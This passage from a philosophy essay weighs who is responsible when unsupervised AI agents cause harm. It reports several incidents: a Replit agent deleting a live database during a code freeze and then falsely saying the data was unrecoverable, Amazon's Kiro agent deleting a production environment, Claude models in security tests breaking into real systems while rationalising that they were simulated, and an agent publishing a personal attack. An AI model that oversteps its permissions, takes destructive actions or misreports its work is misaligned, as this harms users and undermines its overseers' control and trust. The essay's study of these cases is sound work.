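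Many philosophers dislike this part of Fischer's theory, and Fischer has offered to drop it if necessary, while still holding that responsibility depends on an agent's history. Dropping it would bring back the disagreement about training, because Mele's Beth would presumably pass all four tests too. Hakli and Mäkelä would say of the coding agent what Mele says of Beth, that it responds to reasons but other people chose what it would count as a reason. Frankfurt considers only how an agent is now, so for him the same test results would nearly settle the question.

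## What incidents with unsupervised agents show about responsibility

People give an AI agent its task, decide how closely to watch it and control what it can access. Even if no AI agent is a moral agent, these people may be to blame for those decisions when the agent does harm. Records from three cases since mid-2025 are detailed enough to show who decided what.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

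In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a commercial app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody was supposed to change the code. According to SaaStr, the business community he was building the app for, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. It then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but he later recovered it himself.

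Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours working with the agent, but he had no way to enforce the freeze if the agent ignored it. Replit gave the agent direct access to live data, and its apps used a single database for both testing and real customers. It also offered no mode in which users could discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit's design therefore largely determined how much the agent could do without approval. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" about not having realised that there was only one database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

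It is less clear why the agent did it. SaaStr says it "panicked" when its queries came back empty, which is at best a metaphor. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes the agent as confessing to "a catastrophic error in judgment". The quote comes from what appeared to be screenshots that Lemkin posted, and a model may confess because an angry user expects it to. Medsker and Virmani say the agent lied about the recovery and so obstructed its own accountability. But the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so it may just have been mistaken.

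Lemkin seems to have been unsure how to regard the agent. He called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool" in a post that The Stack quotes, but he also accused the agent of lying to him all day. Johnson and Noorman would accept only the first description and look for fault at Replit, and perhaps with Lemkin. Floridi and Sanders could hold the agent accountable without blaming it, and recommend modifying it. Replit responded mostly by changing the agent's surroundings. It separated the two databases, added a planning mode and gave the agent the missing documentation.

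On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the eleven warnings were reasons that the agent failed to act on. One failure does not show that it was incapable of acting on them, since people who ignore a warning usually could have followed it. To find out, a researcher would have to rerun the session with the warnings changed, which nobody outside Replit could easily have done.

### An outage that Amazon blamed on a user

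In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in a region in mainland China. In one of two accounts that GeekWire reports, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to Medsker and Virmani, the agent's task had been to fix a defect.

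Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had wider permissions than expected. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

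In the engineering sense of autonomy, that contrast makes little sense, because an agent's permissions partly determine how autonomously it can act. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but this explains only why the deletion was possible. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the agent's choice of method is part of the explanation for why a defect led to the deletion of a live system. Saying so does not amount to blaming the agent, just as a worn brake can explain a crash without being at fault.

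The employee did not set the level of supervision alone. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but according to Medsker and Virmani it had never extended this rule to AI agents. Its managers had also set a target for 80% of staff to use Kiro weekly. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests its earlier rules were part of the problem.

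Amazon blamed the engineer and cleared the machine. Medsker and Virmani think this response illustrates the confusion between the two meanings of autonomy, but it is the reverse of what they warn against. They are more convincing when they compare the engineer to what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person blamed for a system she had little control over. They overstate their case when they say that no human could have prevented the failure. Perhaps nobody could have intervened once the deletion started, but someone could have narrowed the permissions beforehand.

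A company that sells an agent has a commercial reason to blame the user. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in some later incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

On almost every view of moral agency, people are responsible for the outage. Sullins might grant that Kiro met his first condition, because nobody was directly controlling it when it chose its method. But its conduct gives us no reason to attribute a sense of duty to it. The outage is also weak evidence about whether Kiro could govern itself, since even a well-meaning person can choose a terrible way to repair something.

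### Security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each model's task was to find hidden information on a fictional target. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. An outside company had built the test environments, and Anthropic chose to run the tests without the cybersecurity safeguards it uses on its released models, as is standard for such tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. No person intervened in the runs whose transcripts Anthropic examined in depth.

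When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought they were closer to operational failures. The models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic believed they carried on for that reason. By September it had changed its mind and attributed the conduct to recklessness in pursuing the task and to "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

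We excuse someone who sincerely mistakes a real fight for a rehearsal, but much less readily if she ignored every sign that it was real because she wanted to keep fighting. Anthropic found only weak evidence that the models' stated beliefs differed from their internal states, so it is uncertain how far this comparison applies to them.

Anthropic also ran the kind of experiment that Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original record and edited the evidence. Given clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much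 less often.

An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, but on most of the reruns it kept going. The first result may have been luck, so it would be generous to praise the model for restraint.

By Fischer and Ravizza's definition, that one case makes Mythos 5 weakly reactive to the reasons against what it did. This condition seems to demand little. A guard would meet it even if he stopped hitting a prisoner only when someone proved beyond doubt that the prisoner could feel it, though he would be responding poorly to reasons. Fischer would call the model responsible only if it also met his other conditions, including ownership of the mechanism.

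Hakli and Mäkelä would still attribute the models' conduct to dispositions that training gave them. Gudmunsen's causal-source condition is harder to apply because Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The link between the designers' choices and this behaviour is therefore less clear than in Diana's case. Floridi and Sanders could again recommend correcting the source of the harm. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

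None of these views excuses the people who prepared the tests. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

### Whom people treat as the cause

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. All participants read about a bank robbery in which a powerful AI system hacked hundreds of accounts after being in contact with a user named Henry Brown. They rated how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

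In the second experiment, the researchers varied how much the AI decided. About 160 people took part, with just over 50 reading each version. The effect size in the table is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| Version | AI as cause | User as cause | Effect size | AI's blame | User's blame | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
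| User chooses goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 0.52 | 47.4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
| User chooses goal, AI chooses means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 0.69 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 0.58 | 73.2 | 49.4 | 0.44 |

Participants treated the AI as the main cause once it had chosen the crime. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference, though many philosophers care most about whether an agent sets its own goals. In the first version the user ordered a bank robbery, while in the second he only asked the AI to make money quickly. That difference alone would reduce his blame, so we cannot attribute the whole shift to the AI's autonomy.

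These versions varied who chose the crime. Only the fourth experiment mentioned supervision. In one of its versions, Brown went shopping while the AI worked, and the AI's developer had failed to test it properly. The 78 people who read this version gave Brown an average rating of 38.1 as a cause, lower than the 50.9 in the second experiment, although he now seemed more careless. They rated the developer about as high as the AI. Because the story introduced the poor testing and the shopping trip together, it cannot show how leaving the AI alone affected Brown's rating.

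The description of the technology also affected the ratings. In the fifth experiment, 80 people read that the AI consisted of a language model that planned and a separate tool that acted. Brown's rating as a cause fell to 25.0, about half what it had been when the AI was described as a single system, although he had done the same thing.

A person who chose the same crime attracted more blame than the AI did. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank, he scored 93.9 for blame, compared with 73.8 for the AI when it made that decision (effect size 0.94). People are evidently willing to blame an AI, but their ratings don't show whether it deserves blame, since people might also blame things that can't deserve it, such as a storm that ruins a holiday.

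### Why blame is harder to place when nobody is watching

If the developer in the invoice example had read a command to delete the customer records and approved it, her responsibility would be fairly easy to judge, because she would have known what was about to happen and could have prevented it. If she instead switched on auto-approve and left, we have to judge an earlier and vaguer decision by asking what she could have expected the agent to do, whether she knew the records were there, and whether she had backups.

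The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: a causal connection with some control over the outcome, the ability to consider the consequences, and freedom to act. Leaving an agent unsupervised mainly affects the first two. The user is still causally involved, but has less control over each action and knows less about it. The decisions of other people matter more, including those who set the default permissions, trained the model or decided that one database was enough. Philosophers call this the problem of *many hands*. The encyclopedia's classic example is a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing and a bad interface all contributed to the overdoses.

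A lack of supervision does not by itself move responsibility to the machine. If a woman sets her dog on a neighbour, she is plainly responsible for the bite. If she leaves the gate open and the dog gets out and bites someone, her responsibility is harder to assess, but none of it passes to the dog. Likewise, an AI agent gains no new capacities when its developer stops supervising it. Responsibility is also not a fixed amount to be divided among those involved, since two people who plan a burglary together are not each half as guilty as one person who plans it alone.

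Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a condition they call *tracing*, which is met when a harm leads back to an earlier human decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a developer who goes to the supermarket while her agent is running can be responsible for harm she could not have stopped from there, if it was careless to leave the agent unsupervised. If she took every reasonable precaution, it is harder to trace the harm to a decision she can be blamed for.

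More supervision does not always make it easier to assign blame fairly. Medsker and Virmani argue that a required approval step often just shields the company. In their view, real oversight requires that the reviewer know why the agent proposes an action and whether the action is reversible, have enough time to consider this, and have a power to refuse that the software enforces. An employee who clicks "approve" without these is easy to blame but may have had little chance of preventing the harm.

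### Deciding in advance who answers

Courts can sometimes avoid these difficulties. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Medsker and Virmani describe, Jake Moffatt followed incorrect advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot, and the airline refused to honour it. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that it was not responsible for it. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, holding that a company is liable for the information on its website whether a chatbot or an ordinary page provides it. Moffatt received C$812.

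Even if the chatbot had been a moral agent, the airline could have owed Moffatt the money, just as it might if an employee had given him bad advice. Medsker and Virmani point out that the case was unusually simple, with one victim, a clear loss and an obvious cause. If the people with records in Lemkin's database had suffered a loss, they would have had to work out the roles of Lemkin, Replit and perhaps the company that made the underlying model.

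Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist, proposes settling more of this before anything goes wrong. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Schiavi responds to a case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The person behind the agent later contacted him anonymously and said that it had acted on its own with little oversight. Schiavi fears that treating agents as persons would make such excuses respectable, which he calls "responsibility laundering". His alternative, *authorized agency*, has four parts:

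- an *authority envelope*, which limits what the agent may do, to whom, with what data and under what conditions;
- a *human-of-record*, a publicly named person who authorised those limits and answers for the agent even when it exceeds them;
- *interrupt authority*, the owner's absolute right to pause or disable the agent;
- an *answerability chain*, a traceable path from each action back to whoever authorised it.

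In all three incidents, the limits on the agent's authority were the weak point. Lemkin's freeze existed only as an instruction, the Amazon employee's permissions were wider than expected, and none of the prompts in the Claude tests specified which systems were within bounds. The right to interrupt the agent would have helped less, because someone has to notice the problem in time to use it.

The human-of-record is the most debatable part of the proposal. Someone has to deal with a victim's complaint, and a named person is better than an anonymous owner. But answering for an agent is different from being at fault for what it did. If a company names a junior employee who cannot change the agent's permissions, it has chosen in advance a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for something they had little control over. Schiavi does require the person to have real authority, though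 an outsider would struggle to check this.

### When nobody is fairly to blame

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as computer systems become more complex and harder for people to control directly, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the systems do. If machines cannot be responsible either, nobody can fairly be blamed for some serious harms. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, and it is probably the best practical reason to take machine responsibility seriously.

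The March 2026 experiments do not resolve this worry, although the researchers say their results run counter to it. They found that people still treat developers as a cause even when an AI chose the crime, but Matthias's concern is whether blaming the developers would be *fair*.

Each of the three incidents followed from human decisions that someone could have made differently, so none is a clear example of a responsibility gap. The conduct of the Claude models comes closest, because Anthropic had seen milder misalignment but its tests before release had not revealed any this severe. By contrast, it might be unfair to blame anyone at a company that had tested an agent thoroughly, given it narrow permissions and isolated it properly, if the agent still harmed someone through a flaw that no expert could have foreseen.

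Holding the agent responsible would be an odd way to close the responsibility gap. The victim's wish for someone to blame is not evidence that the agent understood what it was doing or could have chosen better. A theorist who already has evidence of these abilities, such as success in tests of reasons-responsiveness, can cite it without mentioning the gap. Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense is more modest. It involves correcting or deleting the agent, which might prevent further harm but would do little for the person already harmed.

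The company could still owe the victim compensation and an explanation. It chose to run the agent and expected to profit from it, which seems reason enough for it to pay for an accident. Helen Nissenbaum distinguishes liability from accountability. Liability, in her usage, means finding someone to blame and to pay, and once that person is found the others may be let off. Accountability applies to everyone involved, so the engineers, the managers and the user could all have to explain what they did, even if none of them did anything wrong.
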